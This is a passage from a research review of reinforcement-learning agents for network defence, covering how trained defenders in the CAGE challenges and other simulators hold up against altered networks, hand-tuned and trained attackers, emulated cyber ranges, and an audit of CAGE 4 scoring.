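The two ensembles scored best on the original network but lost the most, in percentage terms, when the servers changed places, probably because of their decoys. A decoy works only on a suitable operating system, so a defender that has memorized which decoy belongs at each position will place useless ones after a swap. Adding routes lowered scores less, and only against B-line. Meander takes over every user machine before moving on, so the extra routes made no difference to it.

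Wolk and colleagues consider the added routes the most realistic of the three changes. An organization usually knows what its machines run, but it may not know every path between them. If Wolk and colleagues are right, a defender trained on a slightly inaccurate model of its network might lose up to about 40 percent more points, rather than two or three times as many.

A simple rule that only restores machines, and involves no training, scored within a few percent of its original result on all three networks. But its original total was −823.89, and even the worst result in the table is more than three times better.

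### Tests of graph-based defenders on unseen networks

King and colleagues ran a broader test in Yawning Titan, where they could generate as many networks as they needed. They trained each defender on one random network, then tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a node.

| Defender | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length input | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
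| Graph network with a fixed list of nodes | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph network with shared weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The shared weights, not the graph alone, improved performance on new networks. The defender in the second row also reads the network as a graph, but it joins the results into a fixed list before choosing an action. On new networks of 20 or 40 nodes, it did worse than the defender with no graph.

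The last row is the design that King and colleagues later used for KEEP. It did best on the largest networks, and they suggest that training on a more complex network forced it to learn a more general strategy. When they moved the 40-node version to networks of other sizes, its score stayed close to perfect up to 50 nodes and then declined. The version without a summary scored lower overall but declined more slowly.

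The test was repeated on the Challenge 2 network with the order of all 13 machines shuffled, but with the same attackers and the same network. The scores of the two designs with shared weights changed by less than 2 percent. The score of the design with a fixed list fell from −57.30 to −1,950.72, about the same as choosing actions at random.

The defenders had more trouble when the number of machines changed. Adding or removing one machine usually had little effect on the shared-weight designs, but both struggled when King and colleagues filled the user subnet with eight more machines, partly because the attacker could move to many more machines.

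These results support representing a network as a graph or a set of entities when machines join, leave or change places. They are weaker evidence that trained defenders would work on the networks of entirely different organizations. Yawning Titan's networks vary in shape but all use the same simple nodes. The altered Challenge 2 networks keep the same kinds of machine and the same target. Challenge 4 changes the number of hosts in every episode but keeps the same zones and mission phases.

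### Weaker attackers can be harder to stop

A defender can also become too specialized in its opponent. Wolk and colleagues showed this with RandomMeander, a modified version of the Meander attacker that was less efficient than the attackers their defenders had trained against. Once Meander has exploited a machine, it normally doesn't attack that machine again, even if the defender has since evicted it. RandomMeander can attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls but also returns to those it has lost.

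Over 100 steps, a defender that did nothing scored −794.0 against RandomMeander and −972.43 against Meander, which confirms that the new attacker was weaker. Even so, five of the six trained defenders did worse against RandomMeander, most by only a few points. The second-placed entry fell from −19.45 to −26.83, and the single PPO entry from −22.82 to −37.54. Only the hierarchical entry, which had been the weakest against Meander, improved, from −57.89 to −42.08.

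King and colleagues produced a larger failure by slowing down B-line and Meander. The "sleepy" versions follow the same strategies but do nothing in about half their turns. In the worst case, CardiffUni's winning defender scored 1,982 percent worse, losing about 21 times as many points. The defender identifies its attacker to choose which specialist to use, and it misidentified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong one.

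A graph-based defender from King and colleagues lost half as many points against the slow B-line as against the normal one, and did about the same or slightly better against the slow Meander than against the normal Meander. This was the version with a fixed list of machines, so its resilience did not come from shared weights. It used one policy against both attackers and had no selector that could misidentify the attacker.

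Training against several attackers may also improve a defender's performance against each one. King and colleagues trained one defender against only Meander and another against both Meander and a second attacker. The defender trained only against Meander scored slightly worse against Meander than the one trained against both.

### Different scripts in Challenge 4

Kiely and colleagues tested the best entries from the top four Challenge 4 teams against the default attacker and against stealthier and more aggressive scripted attackers. Singh and colleagues tested H-MARL against aggressive, stealthy and impact-focused attackers, and found that the stealthy attacker was less of a threat.

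The simulator's timing is a possible explanation. A stealthy scan raises fewer alerts than an aggressive one but takes two steps longer, so the attacker needs at least nine steps instead of seven to scan a host, break in and become administrator. This gives the defenders more time to respond and leaves the attacker less of the episode to do damage. Stealth can be much more valuable on a real network, because an intruder may be able to wait for months, whereas a Challenge 4 episode always ends after 500 steps.

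### Wrecker, an attacker set by hand

Rice and colleagues made an impact-focused attacker called Wrecker by manually adjusting the stock attacker's probabilities, without training or automated search. The two attackers have the same actions.

It gets to the damaging actions faster. When it has scanned a host in a subnet it has not yet searched, it tries an exploit 80 percent of the time instead of 50. If it has user-level access there, it tries to escalate 90 percent of the time instead of 50. Once it has administrator access, it chooses Impact or degrading services 95 percent of the time, up from 50.

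Wrecker also returns to hosts it controls. When it picks its next host, it puts 64 percent of the weight on hosts where it already has administrator access, whereas the stock attacker picks at random.

Over 100 episodes, KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 against the stock attacker to −1115.65 against Wrecker, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both losses grew about sixfold, far more than variation between runs could explain.

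Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against several milder versions, which help separate the effects of the two changes. Every version below the first row uses Wrecker's action probabilities.

| Attacker | Weight on hosts it already controls | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stock attacker | No preference | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities only | No preference | −316.62 |
| Milder Wrecker | 4% | −325.11 |
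| Milder Wrecker | 16% | −539.17 |
| Milder Wrecker | 32% | −773.08 |
| Milder Wrecker | 48% | −928.16 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1115.65 |

The attacker's faster route to damaging actions added about 129 points to KEEP's losses, and its returns to captured hosts added another 799. KEEP's good score in the contest therefore depended heavily on an attacker that tended to leave a host after breaking into it. An attacker that stays to exploit the host is not unusual, and the three-host example at the start used one.

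Much of the damage was avoidable in principle. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that could see which hosts the attacker held. The supervisor could order a Restore whenever a defender was free and not already cleaning up a compromised host. With this help, KEEP averaged −327.54 against Wrecker. A real defender would not have perfect information, but the result shows that the available actions were good enough to contain Wrecker and that KEEP's main difficulty was knowing where and when to use them.

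### Trident, an attacker trained against each defender

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against specific defenders. Trident uses a language model to produce attack strategies for the simulators. The team tested it on four Challenge 4 defenders and one CyberWheel defender, and trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each for comparison.

The table gives average scores, with the percentage change from the default attacker in parentheses. A positive percentage means that the defender did worse.

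| Defender | Default attacker | Ordinary trained attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 (54%) | −2083.68 (930%) |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 (105%) | −849.85 (541%) |
| Another H-MARL version | −940.87 | −314.52 (−67%) | −2241.72 (138%) |
| Single policy per defender | −171.09 | −262.13 (53%) | −1716.73 (903%) |
| Average change in Challenge 4 | | 36% | 628% |
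| CyberWheel defender | 4574.59 | −66.35 (101%) | 35.70 (99%) |

The losses in Challenge 4 are large for all four defenders. Trident caused losses this large only after training, but the untrained version still worsened scores by an average of 183 percent across the attempts that ran successfully. A defender that does well against the stock attacker can therefore be weak against an opponent that has had a chance to study it.

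Still, the percentages need care. A score in Challenge 4 has no natural lower limit at zero, so a loss can exceed 100 percent. The formula is

change = (default score − new score) / |default score|

The retrained KEEP lost 1,881 more points than before, a 930 percent increase over its original loss of 202.34. Its total loss was therefore 10.3 times the original. Across the four defenders, losses rose by an average of 628 percent, to about 7.3 times their original level.

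Because the formula divides by the original loss, the same added loss produces a larger percentage decline for a better defender. An extra loss of 1,000 points would be a 754 percent decline for H-MARL Expert but only 106 percent for the other H-MARL version. Trident increased the four defenders' combined loss by 376 percent, which is still severe but well below the 628 percent found by averaging their individual percentages.

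The choice matters even more for the ordinary trained attacker. The 36 percent average decline against it includes one defender that scored much better against it than against the default script (−314.52 rather than −940.87). Without that defender, the average decline is 71 percent. By total points lost, the ordinary attacker did about 20 percent less damage than the script.

This unusual result also shows that the ordinary attacker was poorly trained in at least one case. An attacker trained well against a defender should do at least as well as a fixed script, provided it can take the same actions as the script. The small average decline is therefore weak evidence that the defenders can resist ordinary trained attackers.

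In CyberWheel, the ordinary attacker did about as well as Trident. Scores there are normally positive, so a loss of 100 percent means that the defender's reward has fallen to zero. Each attacker reduced the reward by about 4,500 points, which was almost all of it, and the gap between them was only 102 points. Trident's large advantage in Challenge 4 may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of training an ordinary attacker there as to the defenders.

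Wrecker, which uses a few settings chosen by hand, did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as Trident, a trained language model. H-MARL Expert scored −842.76 against Wrecker in Rice and colleagues' tests and −849.85 against Trident. Trident did much more damage than Wrecker to KEEP, but the two teams tested different copies of KEEP. Masukawa and colleagues retrained it, while Rice and colleagues tested a saved copy and found that its recorded training recipe differs from the one described in the paper.

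Masukawa and colleagues kept the five defenders' policies fixed while training a separate Trident attacker against each one, then measured each attacker's performance on episodes set aside for testing. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but it gives the attacker a considerable advantage. A real intruder could do the same only with a simulator and a copy of the defender, or something close to it. That is plausible for KEEP and H-MARL Expert, whose weights are public, but less so for a private defender that its owner regularly retrains.

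In a red-team evaluation, also from 2026, Shaikh and colleagues test a Challenge 4 defender against language-model attackers and measure how far each attack progresses. Rice and colleagues raise a question about the setup. The attackers choose an action at every step, but the simulator discards any action sent while an earlier one is still running. Shaikh and colleagues do not say whether the attackers wait for each action to finish. If the attackers don't wait, many of their actions may be discarded, and the defender could look stronger than it is.

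### Can training both sides together help?

The obvious response to Trident is to let the defender learn as well. In joint training, researchers alternate between training a new attacker against the current defenders and a new defender against the current attackers. They keep earlier versions in the pool so that neither side loses its ability to counter earlier opponents. They can stop when neither side finds a better strategy.

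Exploitability measures how close they are to that point. It adds up the points each side could gain by switching to its best response while the other stayed the same. The table gives a small example from Foley and colleagues' results for their Challenge 2 specialists, in points lost over 100 steps.

| | B-line attacks | Meander attacks |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist defends | 12.95 | 269.64 |
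| Meander specialist defends | 24.91 | 17.71 |

Suppose each side has to choose one strategy before the episode starts. If the B-line specialist faces B-line, the defender has made its best choice, but the attacker could gain 256.69 points by switching to Meander, so the exploitability is 256.69. If the Meander specialist faces B-line, the attacker has no reason to switch and the defender could gain only 11.96 points by switching. The exploitability is then 11.96, even though the defender's score is worse than in the first case.

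Neither side can gain by changing its strategy when the defender uses the Meander specialist in about 97 percent of episodes and the attacker uses B-line in about 95 percent. The defender then loses 24.6 points on average, almost twice as many as the B-line specialist loses against B-line. A robust defender may therefore look worse on a leaderboard whose attackers are known in advance.

One defense contractor reports that joint training on Challenge 2 reduced exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50. The fall is encouraging, but true exploitability cannot be negative, because either side can always keep its current strategy. Researchers usually have to estimate it by training new opponents, and a negative estimate means that those opponents did worse than the ones already in the pool. Failing to find a weakness this way does not prove that there was none. In Challenge 4, for example, the ordinary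 trained attacker missed weaknesses that Trident later exposed.

Joint training can also be unstable because each side's opponent keeps changing. Wolk and colleagues note that earlier experiments with self-play, in which both sides learn by playing each other, had trouble converging on a good defense. A simpler version of the problem, in which the defender mainly decides when to act, gave more robust results.

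Adding one strong attacker to the training is not enough either. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP further against Wrecker in three runs. KEEP's average score against Wrecker improved by 26, 72 and 109 points, a small part of the more than 900 points that Wrecker had added to its losses. They then repeated the experiment with the milder version that puts 32 percent of its weight on captured hosts. One run improved KEEP's score against that attacker by 70 points, and the other two lowered it by 52 and 124.

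## What do the simulators leave out, and do trained agents work on real machines?

The simulators leave out much of what makes network defense hard, including messy logs, commands that fail, and vulnerabilities nobody knows about. Agents trained in simulation can still work on virtual machines that run real software, but the clearest successes are agents trained to attack small networks. In the largest test of trained defenders outside a simulator, which used 37 virtual machines, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender against one of the two attackers. No study has yet shown that a trained defender can protect a production network (one an organization depends on for its work).

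### Whom does each simplification favor?

Whatever a gym leaves out tends to make the game easier for one side, and this affects the scores.

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government discussed the weaknesses of existing gyms in an online workshop in November 2025. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusions. The rules of each gym usually make clear whether a simplification helps the attacker or the defender, though the paper does not sort them that way.

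| Simplification | Example | Side it mainly favors |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or probability decides each exploit | NASim, CyberBattleSim, CybORG | Attacker in a single step, defender over a whole attack |
| Tidy alerts replace raw logs | Yawning Titan can report every compromise | Defender |
| Short, fixed list of actions | CybORG in Challenge 2 | Attacker |
| Small network | Ten nodes in Kunz and colleagues' CyberBattleSim tests | Defender |
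| Agents take turns | Yawning Titan | Defender |
| Scripted users | CybORG in Challenge 4 | Defender |
| No unknown vulnerabilities | CyberBattleSim | Defender |

In CAGE Challenge 2, a fixed table determines which exploits can work on each host. According to *CybORG++*, the attacker can get into the first enterprise server only by guessing SSH passwords, but has five ways into the second. It never has to find the right version of an exploit or get it to run. Many simulators also offer a single "network discovery" action, while a real attack team may choose among more than ten methods, each suited to a different configuration (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*). This simplification makes each step easier for the attacker, but it also prevents the attacker from trying a different technique when the first one fails.

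Participants in the workshop complained about "magic" observations, which include facts from the simulator's internal state that no monitoring tool could reliably report, such as whether a host is compromised. The learning defender that Kunz and colleagues built for CyberBattleSim receives this information. Some gyms instead give the defender too little information. Challenge 2 reduces each machine to four bits, far less than a human analyst could find in its logs. Hicks and colleagues recommend CyberWheel's approach, which builds the defender's observations from existing detection tools.

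Simulated alerts can include errors, but the errors are usually simple. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained defenders with various rates of false and missed alerts, and these defenders outperformed hand-written rules. Their simulator generated each error independently at random, but errors on a real network can follow a pattern, such as when a nightly backup sets off the same false alert every time.

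**Actions.** *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that the Challenge 2 defender lacks many of the actions available to human defenders, such as isolating a machine or changing a firewall rule. A short list of actions is easier to learn but gives the defender fewer ways to stop an attack.

The actions that are simulated lack realistic side effects. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator cannot reveal the side effects of a real configuration change, such as a firewall rule that also blocks a service the designer forgot to model. This omission favors the defender.

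The simulated networks are small, which gives the defender fewer hosts to watch and fewer choices to learn about. In Nyberg and Johnson's simulations, trained defenders did worse as the attack graph, a map of the steps open to the attacker, grew. Even the Challenge 4 network, with up to 128 hosts, is small compared with that of a company with thousands of laptops.

Real attackers, users and defenders act at the same time, but in Yawning Titan the attacker moves first in each step, so the defender can clean a node before the step ends. Hicks and colleagues warn that the order of turns affects what agents learn. They also object to treating every step as the same length of time, since a scan may take seconds and a restoration several minutes. Challenge 4 partly solves this by making some actions last longer than others. R3ACE, a newer gym, replaces steps with continuous time, but its developers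 have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

In Challenge 4, simulated users trigger false alerts with a fixed probability. Real staff are less predictable, and a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop their work. PrimAITE lets a designer specify each host's normal activity, but someone still has to produce enough realistic patterns for training.

A gym's designer decides in advance which vulnerabilities exist. A real intruder may use one that no defender has heard of, or attack the defender program itself. FARLAND, an early gym, partly modeled attacks on the defender program by letting attackers manipulate what the defender observed.

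### Errors in the Challenge 2 code

The simplifications above were deliberate, but the Challenge 2 version of CybORG also contained mistakes. *CybORG++* describes three main kinds:

- **Invalid actions.** The simulator treated one decoy, a fake Vsftpd file server, as a fake Apache web server. No action could remove another decoy once the defender had placed it. Some exploits also failed on hosts where they should have worked.
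- **Inconsistent rewards.** The defender was supposed to lose points when the attacker exploited a host, but only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty.
- **Reduced visibility.** The defender's observations sometimes missed a successful exploit, which made intrusions on certain hosts much harder to detect.

Some of these errors favored the defender, such as a permanent decoy, and others favored the attacker, such as a missed exploit. A missing penalty raises the defender's score without making the network safer. A defender may also learn to rely on an error.

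The developers of CybORG++ think the bugs probably influenced defenders' strategies, but they did not measure how much each bug changed the scores. The best indication is that CardiffUni's design lost 16 percent more points against B-line when Bates and colleagues retrained it after two bug fixes. Those two bugs may not be among those listed here, and some of the difference may come from the retraining itself.

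Hicks and colleagues list six problems that CyberWheel's developers found when they first tried to extend the Challenge 2 code. Most are missing features or design limits, such as weak attackers and a lack of visualization tools. The clearest coding fault is dead code, meaning code that serves no purpose but remains in the program. Challenge 4 also has defects. For example, its published tables omit the Restore penalty.

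MiniCAGE, the lightweight rewrite in *CybORG++*, ran about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast as the original in tests with four workloads. The 950-fold gain came from running 100 simulations in parallel on a single processor.

To check that MiniCAGE behaved like the original, the team ran three simple scripted defenders against B-line and Meander in both versions, with 500 episodes for each pair. The scores matched almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the basic rules are the same, but a trained defender explores details that the scripts may never reach. MiniCAGE also gives defenders extra information about past scans and decoys by default, so its scores are not directly comparable with contest scores.

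### Can an attacker move from one gym to another?

A policy that has learned general tactics should work in more than one simulator. In October 2026, Saika and colleagues tested this by taking attackers trained in CyberWheel and running them in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without retraining.

The gyms describe hosts differently and offer different actions, so the team wrote a translator based on the usual stages of an attack, such as discovering a service, exploiting it and stealing data. The policy chooses which host to attack further, and the translator finds the command that does this in the new gym. The translator also converts the new gym's observations into a standard list of how far the attack on each host has progressed.

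Even after translation, the numbers can follow different patterns because the gyms have different network sizes and rewards. One version therefore adds an encoder, a neural network that transforms the observations further. During training, a second neural network learns to predict which gym each observation came from, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as difficult as possible.

The table shows how often each version won. The CyberWheel figures come from the NetSecGame experiment.

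| Attacker | CyberWheel | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Hand-written translator | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

Both translated attackers won almost half their games in NetSecGame, so some of what they had learned was useful there. The attacker with the encoder won no more often in NetSecGame than the one without it, and it did much worse in CyberWheel. That drop is the only reason the encoder reduced the gap between the two gyms from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, the result Saika and colleagues emphasize.

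In CyberBattleSim, the attacker succeeded completely with the encoder. Without it, the input had the right length but its numbers had different meanings, and the attacker failed completely, effectively doing nothing. The perfect result comes from only 20 episodes, all on networks whose nodes form a simple chain.

The study offers much weaker evidence about real software. For NASim's emulator, Saika and colleagues compared only the mix of actions that different policies used, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes. The divergence from a policy run on the emulator was 0.085 and 0.087 for the translated policies and 0.111 for the untranslated one. But two attackers can use the same proportions of scans and exploits while attacking different hosts or acting in a different order. The team left full emulation results for future work, citing obstacles such as mismatched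 exploit versions, delayed evidence of success, and services that behave inconsistently.

### Attackers on emulated networks

CybORG's 66 percent success rate in emulation was for attackers on three hosts, not defenders. Frydman and colleagues note that the CAGE challenges run only in simulation, and Vyas and colleagues report that CybORG's emulator is closed source. Contest scores are therefore not direct evidence that the winning defenders would work on an emulated network, and most outsiders cannot test them on the original emulator.

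The developers of CyGIL, a gym from Canada's defense research agency, start with an emulated network and generate the simulator from recordings of what happens there. The attacker uses CALDERA, a tool that human teams also use to test networks. CyGIL records what the attacker observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then estimates the probability of each result as

*P* = number of times the result followed / number of times the attacker tried the action in that situation

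If an attacker tried an exploit ten times in the same situation and gained access seven times, the exploit would work 70 percent of the time in the simulator. Nobody has to write rules for the exploit or guess its success rate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a network of Windows and Linux machines. The attacker began on one machine and had to take over the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. The attacker could use 16 types of action, and the best route took six steps. Training on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days, depending on the algorithm. In a generated simulator, three algorithms took an average of about 6, 17 and 26 minutes to find the best route.

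Those times do not include collecting the recordings, which takes the most time. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator, because random actions rarely lead far into the network. The team needed recordings from a complete training run in the emulator, so the simulator initially saved no time.

Li and colleagues then alternated between the emulator and the simulator. They trained an attacker in the emulator for 35.5 hours, generated a rough simulator and used it to find a better policy. They ran that policy in the emulator to collect more useful recordings, then used those to generate a better simulator. The stages they list took about 37 hours in total, and the final attacker followed the best route in all 50 emulator tests.

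This is the strongest transfer result for an attacker, but the team tested the agent on the same network they had used to build the simulator. The method may also be harder to apply to defenders. When an agent tries an action that is missing from the recordings, the simulator has no recorded outcome to return. For an attacker, it is usually reasonable to treat the action as having failed and changed nothing, but Li and colleagues warn that this often does not hold for a defender. The first paper on the gym, *CyGIL* (2021), announced plans to add defenders, but Frydman and colleagues still classify CyGIL as attack-only.

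### The 2026 cyber-range test

In September 2026, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues reported a much larger test of defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They used Crate, a cyber range (an emulated network for security exercises) run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their network had 37 virtual machines, including payroll, email and file servers and employee computers.

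The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that runs real attacks. In its "Guided" setting, it ignored machines not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available. Some episodes also had simulated employees who exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites.

Every 30 seconds, the defender checked for new alerts and could switch off one machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The monitoring software used hundreds of detection rules, and the team had matched their alerts to 11 types of attack step. An episode lasted two hours, roughly the time Lore needed to reach its goals without interference.

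Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender lost the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings for each machine the attacker controlled. It also lost the availability rating of each machine it had switched off, or half that rating if it had only blocked the machine's traffic. The defender therefore lost 7 points per step for an employee computer the attacker controlled, and 5 for one it had switched off. It had no command for switching a machine back on, so a single false alert early in an episode could lead to a loss of about 1,200 points.

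The team trained two defenders in its own MAL Simulator, using 2 million steps with varied attackers, starting points and network layouts. Both used a graph-based policy that could handle a changing number of hosts. One trained with accurate alerts, and the other with a 1 percent rate of false alerts and a 1 percent rate of missed alerts for each attack step. Neither received further training on the cyber range.

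The team compared them with a defender that did nothing and one that followed a fixed rule, responding to every alert on the affected machine. Each automated defender played about 30 of the 134 episodes. Five people with experience in log analysis also played one episode each. The table gives average scores.

| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
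|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −11,020 | −10,875 | −2,904 | −2,883 |
| Fixed rule | −11,586 | −12,157 | −4,721 | −9,525 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | −12,422 | −14,270 | −6,307 | −13,205 |
| Trained with alert errors | −7,779 | −8,597 | −3,214 | −5,812 |
| People | Not tested | −2,875 | Not tested | −2,956 |

The defender trained with accurate alerts did worse than both the fixed rule and doing nothing in all four conditions. It was good at stopping Lore but switched off far too much. Against the Guided attacker with users present, it reduced attack damage by about 1,400 points but lost almost 11,800 points through its own actions.

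Training with alert errors reduced the total loss by 37 to 56 percent. The resulting defender was the only automated one that beat doing nothing, and it did so only against the Exploratory attacker. Its results there varied widely, with standard deviations of about 5,700 points without users and 4,700 with them. Its average score across all four conditions, weighted equally, was −6,351, compared with −6,921 for doing nothing.

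False alerts explain much of the problem. Nyberg and colleagues measured false-alert rates of 1.7 percent per attack step without users and 3.3 percent with them, both above the 1 percent used in training. These rates apply separately to each kind of attack step, so false alerts add up quickly.

The ranking also depends on how the designers weighed security against disruption. On the published averages, for the better trained defender to match doing nothing, damage from the Guided attacker would have to count about 1.25 times as much on a network without users and about 3.4 times as much on one with users.

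People avoided most of the unnecessary shutdowns. Against the Exploratory attacker, they lost a third as many points as the best trained defender. Against the Guided attacker, they scored about the same as a defender that did nothing, which suggests that the two available commands could achieve little. But only two people faced the Exploratory attacker and three faced the Guided one. They could also read the logs themselves, while the programs received only the translated alerts.

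The test is more realistic than a simulation, but it still gave the defenders some help. The team matched alerts to attack steps using a week of data from the same attacker and simulated users. It also used only one basic network, sometimes with up to three machines removed. In their separate paper on the MAL Simulator, Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully compare its predictions with the emulated network, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance came from the simulator and how much from the policies.

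### Problems that appeared only on the cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues also describe several practical failures that a typical simulator would not have produced:

- The first version of the blocking command also stopped a machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there.
- Some defensive commands never ran because the monitoring system's queue was full, but the defender assumed that they had worked.
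- Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had switched them off. The team eventually removed this ability.
- The team planned to let defenders delete compromised user accounts, but Lore usually took over the administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine.
- Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the team initially credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with a defender that did nothing.

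The last failure matters for any test of automated defense, because the results can look exactly the same whether the attacker is broken or the defense is successful. The team later started each day with an undefended run to confirm that Lore was working.

### Other defenders outside the simulator

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence program also trained a defender in the PrimAITE simulator and transferred it to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment with virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 account of "some success" after a major engineering effort, but give no scores.

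Another option is to train on the emulated network itself, which removes the need for transfer but makes every step slow. All the earlier studies of this kind that Nyberg and colleagues found used fewer than ten hosts and assumed that the network would not change.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) used eight hosts running real web, database and remote-login services. Every five seconds, the defender could isolate or reboot a host, increase its logging, place a decoy or wait. Simulated staff generated realistic activity that could be mistaken for an attack. For example, an administrator's routine health check produced a port scan that looked the same as an intruder's.

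Each training run lasted three days and used eight copies of the emulated network. An episode took about eight minutes, so a run could include at most about 4,100 episodes. To learn from so few, the defender trained a neural network to predict how the emulated network would respond to its actions. It then practiced mostly on these predictions and returned to the emulated network to collect more data.

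The defender also had two additions designed for this task, one to separate the effects of ordinary user activity from those of its own actions and one to predict the attacker's next move. The table shows average scores against a cautious attacker, which leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, and a bold one, which often continues.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
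| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Same method without the two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning algorithm | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Doing nothing | −178 | −285 |

Unlike the defenders on the Swedish cyber range, this defender clearly beat both doing nothing and the hand-written rules. But it was tested on the same network and against the same two scripted attackers it had trained on, while the Swedish defenders had never acted on their target network before. The two tests also penalized disruption differently.

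During training, FOE-Dreamer received the attacker's actual moves so that it could learn to predict them. This information would be hard to provide elsewhere, and Rainbow did not get it. The version without the additions did not use it either but still beat Rainbow, so the information does not explain the whole advantage.

### What remains untested on production networks

Du and Kiekintveld call their test system an "operational network" but explain that it is not a production network with real attackers and users. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organization, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

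No study has yet shown that a trained defender reduces the damage from real intrusions on a production network. Studies also haven't measured how often a defender would interrupt real staff over weeks or months, or how well it would cope as software, accounts and machines changed. The emulated tests used scripted or automated attackers and known weaknesses, so they provide little evidence of how a defender would perform against a person who studies it and changes tactics.

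Learning on a production network would be difficult even if the owner accepted the disruption. The defenders described here learn from penalties for successful attacks, which a gym can calculate because it records when an attack succeeds. On a real network, an intrusion that nobody notices would produce no penalty, so the defender could learn to ignore such intrusions.

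## What does a CAGE 4 score measure?

A CAGE Challenge 4 score combines the harm to the network with a penalty for every Restore the defenders order, and luck also affects it a good deal. The score can distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but probably not the top two leaderboard entries from each other. The evidence comes from a November 2026 preprint by Rice and colleagues, who reran both public baselines, read the simulator's code, and recorded what the simulator did at every step. Other researchers have had little time to check this audit, but the team released its tools and the recordings behind its numbers.

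### Do the published scores hold up?

Rice and colleagues reran both baselines, and the published scores fell inside the 95 percent intervals from the new runs. They ran KEEP four times on the same 100 random networks, changing only the random draws it uses to pick its actions. It averaged −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51, which gives a mean of −191.34 and an interval from −202.61 to −180.07. Its leaderboard score is −193.68. H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 over four runs, with an interval from −140.61 to −122.08, and its published score is −129.53.

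The audit therefore supports the published numbers for these two defenders. Its criticisms concern what other researchers infer from such numbers.

### The silent drop

Agents in Challenge 4 are supposed to wait for one action to finish before starting another, but the simulator still accepts orders from an agent that doesn't wait. Rice and colleagues traced what happens to them:

1. In each step, the simulator collects an order for every agent.
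2. If the agent is idle, the simulator starts the action. If the agent is busy, the simulator discards the order without saving it for later or returning an error.
3. The busy agent's observation says "in progress", which refers to the earlier action. The log records the agent as having done nothing in that step.
4. The simulator deducts a point for every Restore that the defenders ordered, including any it has just discarded.

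Suppose a defender orders a Restore in step 1, which will keep it busy through step 5, and repeats the order in each of the next four steps. The simulator resets the host once and deducts 5 points. A defender that ordered the same Restore and then waited would lose 1 point, although the network would be in exactly the same condition. (Both would also lose any points for users who couldn't work during the reset.)

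A defender can avoid this only if it can detect when an action is still in progress. The official CAGE Challenge tutorial, *Taking an Action*, lists "in progress" as one of four values in the success field of the raw observation. But the standard list of numbers that TTCP provides for learned defenders omits this field, so a defender that relies on the list has to track how long its actions take.

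The maintainers consider dropping these actions intended behavior. According to Rice and colleagues, the challenge lead wrote on the project's issue tracker in April 2024 that the simulator ignores additional actions while a defender is carrying one out. The audit found no earlier report that defenders are penalized for a discarded Restore.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert both read the busy signal and wait, so the drop doesn't distort their published scores. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of this precaution by switching it off and replaying the same 100 networks.

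| Defender | Busy check on | Busy check off | Points lost | Additional Restore charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. Its score more than doubled in size only because it lost points for Restores that never ran. For KEEP, these penalties slightly exceed the total loss because the rest of its score improved by 3.87 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

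The check also accounts for most of the gap between the two defenders' scores, which is 50.89 points with their checks on and would be 4.49 points without them. A new defender that lacks a check could therefore score below both baselines while protecting the network equally well. Nobody has measured how often this happens, because the audit did not include a defender built on the standard list of numbers.

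### Orders from a supervisor

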